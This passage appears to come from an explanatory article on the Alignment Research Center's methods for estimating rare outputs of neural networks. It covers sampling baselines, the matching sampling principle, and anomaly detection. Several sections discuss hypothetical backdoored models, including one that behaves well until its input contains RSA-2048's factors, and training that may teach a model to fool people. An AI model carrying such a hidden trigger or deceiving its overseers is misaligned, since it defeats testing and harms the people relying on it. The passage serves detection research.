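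In experiments at width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling when they tracked cumulants up to fourth order. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or for narrow networks when the required error becomes very small.

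### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on rare events, the team replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, and allowed the method about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

The method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10^-6, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695. Sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and always answering 0 would have an error of 100%. The method outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695, at around 2 × 10^-8. Relative to the budget, this is almost as rare as the rarest targets in the 2024 study, which were about 15,000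 times less likely than one in 65,536.

However, rare events in a wide random network are much easier to extrapolate to than those in a trained transformer. In the random network, the number compared with the threshold is a sum of many small, weakly related contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve and a few cumulants can describe its tail well. A model with a rare hidden switch may have a tail unrelated to the shape of the rest of the distribution.

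The team also tested whether a calculated estimate could serve as a training signal. They used gradient descent on an estimate of the error to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, although it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training made the smaller network's weights less random. The training minimised an average error, so the experiment did not test whether the method can reduce the probability of a rare event.

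The Alignment Research Center has since joined AIcrowd, which runs machine learning competitions, in launching a contest to improve its algorithms for random perceptrons.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures more broadly that a mechanistic method can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. Hilton calls this the matching sampling principle. He reasons that sampling is a kind of blind search, so someone who understands the structure of the problem should be able to do at least as well by choosing what to check.

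In the version that ARC endorses, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation that is not much longer than the weights themselves. Given the explanation and a budget of N runs, the estimator must

- take no longer than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor,
- have an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples, over many randomly chosen questions about the network, and
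- be mechanistic, so it may not assume that unseen behaviour resembles what it has seen.

ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation from its structure suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation showed that the output depends on only the first 10 bits, the estimator could run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The third condition is severe without an explanation. If the estimator checks 100 inputs, gets a 1 every time and has no other information, it may count only those 100 inputs as producing a 1.

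Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events, because sampling estimates them so poorly. With N runs, the squared error of sampling is about p/N, while an estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², so answering 0 satisfies the second condition whenever p is below 1/N. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The case for using these methods on rare outputs depends on that expectation, which is not part of the principle.

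ARC also has to find the explanation. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. If training could hide a trigger in a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished network would find it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms, using about as much compute as training itself. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of ARC's researchers, says the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

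### Correlations outside the network

Matolcsi's example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts shows how much an estimate can depend on correlations in the world rather than in the model. The estimate of 8 × 10^-12 assumed that the three properties are independent. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10^-4, 25 million times as high.

ARC's 2026 account allows an estimator to use samples to model the inputs, as long as it analyses the network mechanistically. The reason is that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, the estimator can infer the mean from observed inputs and then calculate how the network responds to that distribution.

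This approach is promising when a few measurable numbers describe the inputs. It doesn't resolve Matolcsi's example, because the sample contains only two prompts with each property, too few to show how often all three properties occur together. ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem.

### Long outputs with countless routes

In another of Matolcsi's examples, the task is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words as a prompt, writes a reply of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". He considers this impossible to estimate reliably because so many different stories could lead to that ending. If the model can also search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

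When an audience member raised a similar concern, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle many steps of random output and even calls to a Python interpreter. He admitted this sounded "kind of scarily ambitious". According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual reply is again that an estimator needs only as much information as the model contains.

Unlike in the hash example, sampling can use a shortcut here if the model's replies are random. Yang and colleagues added up next-token probabilities for single tokens, and the same method can be extended to the five-word threat. This doesn't fully answer Matolcsi's objection, because the samples could still miss a few unusual stories that account for most of the true probability.

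### A trigger outside every test distribution

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, proposed the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. The model can check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication, but its testers can't find the correct one. If the number's two prime factors are each 1,024 bits long, a random number of that length matches one of them with probability about 10^-308.

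Even a perfectly accurate estimator could be useless here. If the test distribution includes random guesses at the factors, the trigger has a probability near 10^-308, and Matolcsi points out that a training signal this small would be lost in the noise. But once someone factors the number and publishes the result, the factors could appear in the model's input at any time.

Nobody can say when that will happen. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, 16 days after the previous record. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers RSA-2048 still beyond the reach of conventional computers. Rumours spread in late November that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 encryption, but Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of this as of 5 December.

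Testers might get around the problem by describing a distribution that they cannot sample from. Hilton gives the example of all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. Testers could similarly ask how a model would behave on inputs that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048. An estimator might be able to use the fact that the factors multiply to RSA-2048 without knowing what they are. But the testers would first have to guess which puzzle triggers the behavior. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the trigger could instead be some prediction about the future that the testers had never considered.

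ARC's broader answer is again that the estimator should match the information in the model. If the model contains information that a particular trigger is likely to appear, the estimator has to find and use it, which comes close to eliciting latent knowledge. Matolcsi mentions mechanistic anomaly detection as an alternative that would not require anyone to anticipate the trigger. This method would monitor the model in use and flag an output that looked good for different reasons than outputs did in training. In its 2026 account, ARC calls this hope sensible but says nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.
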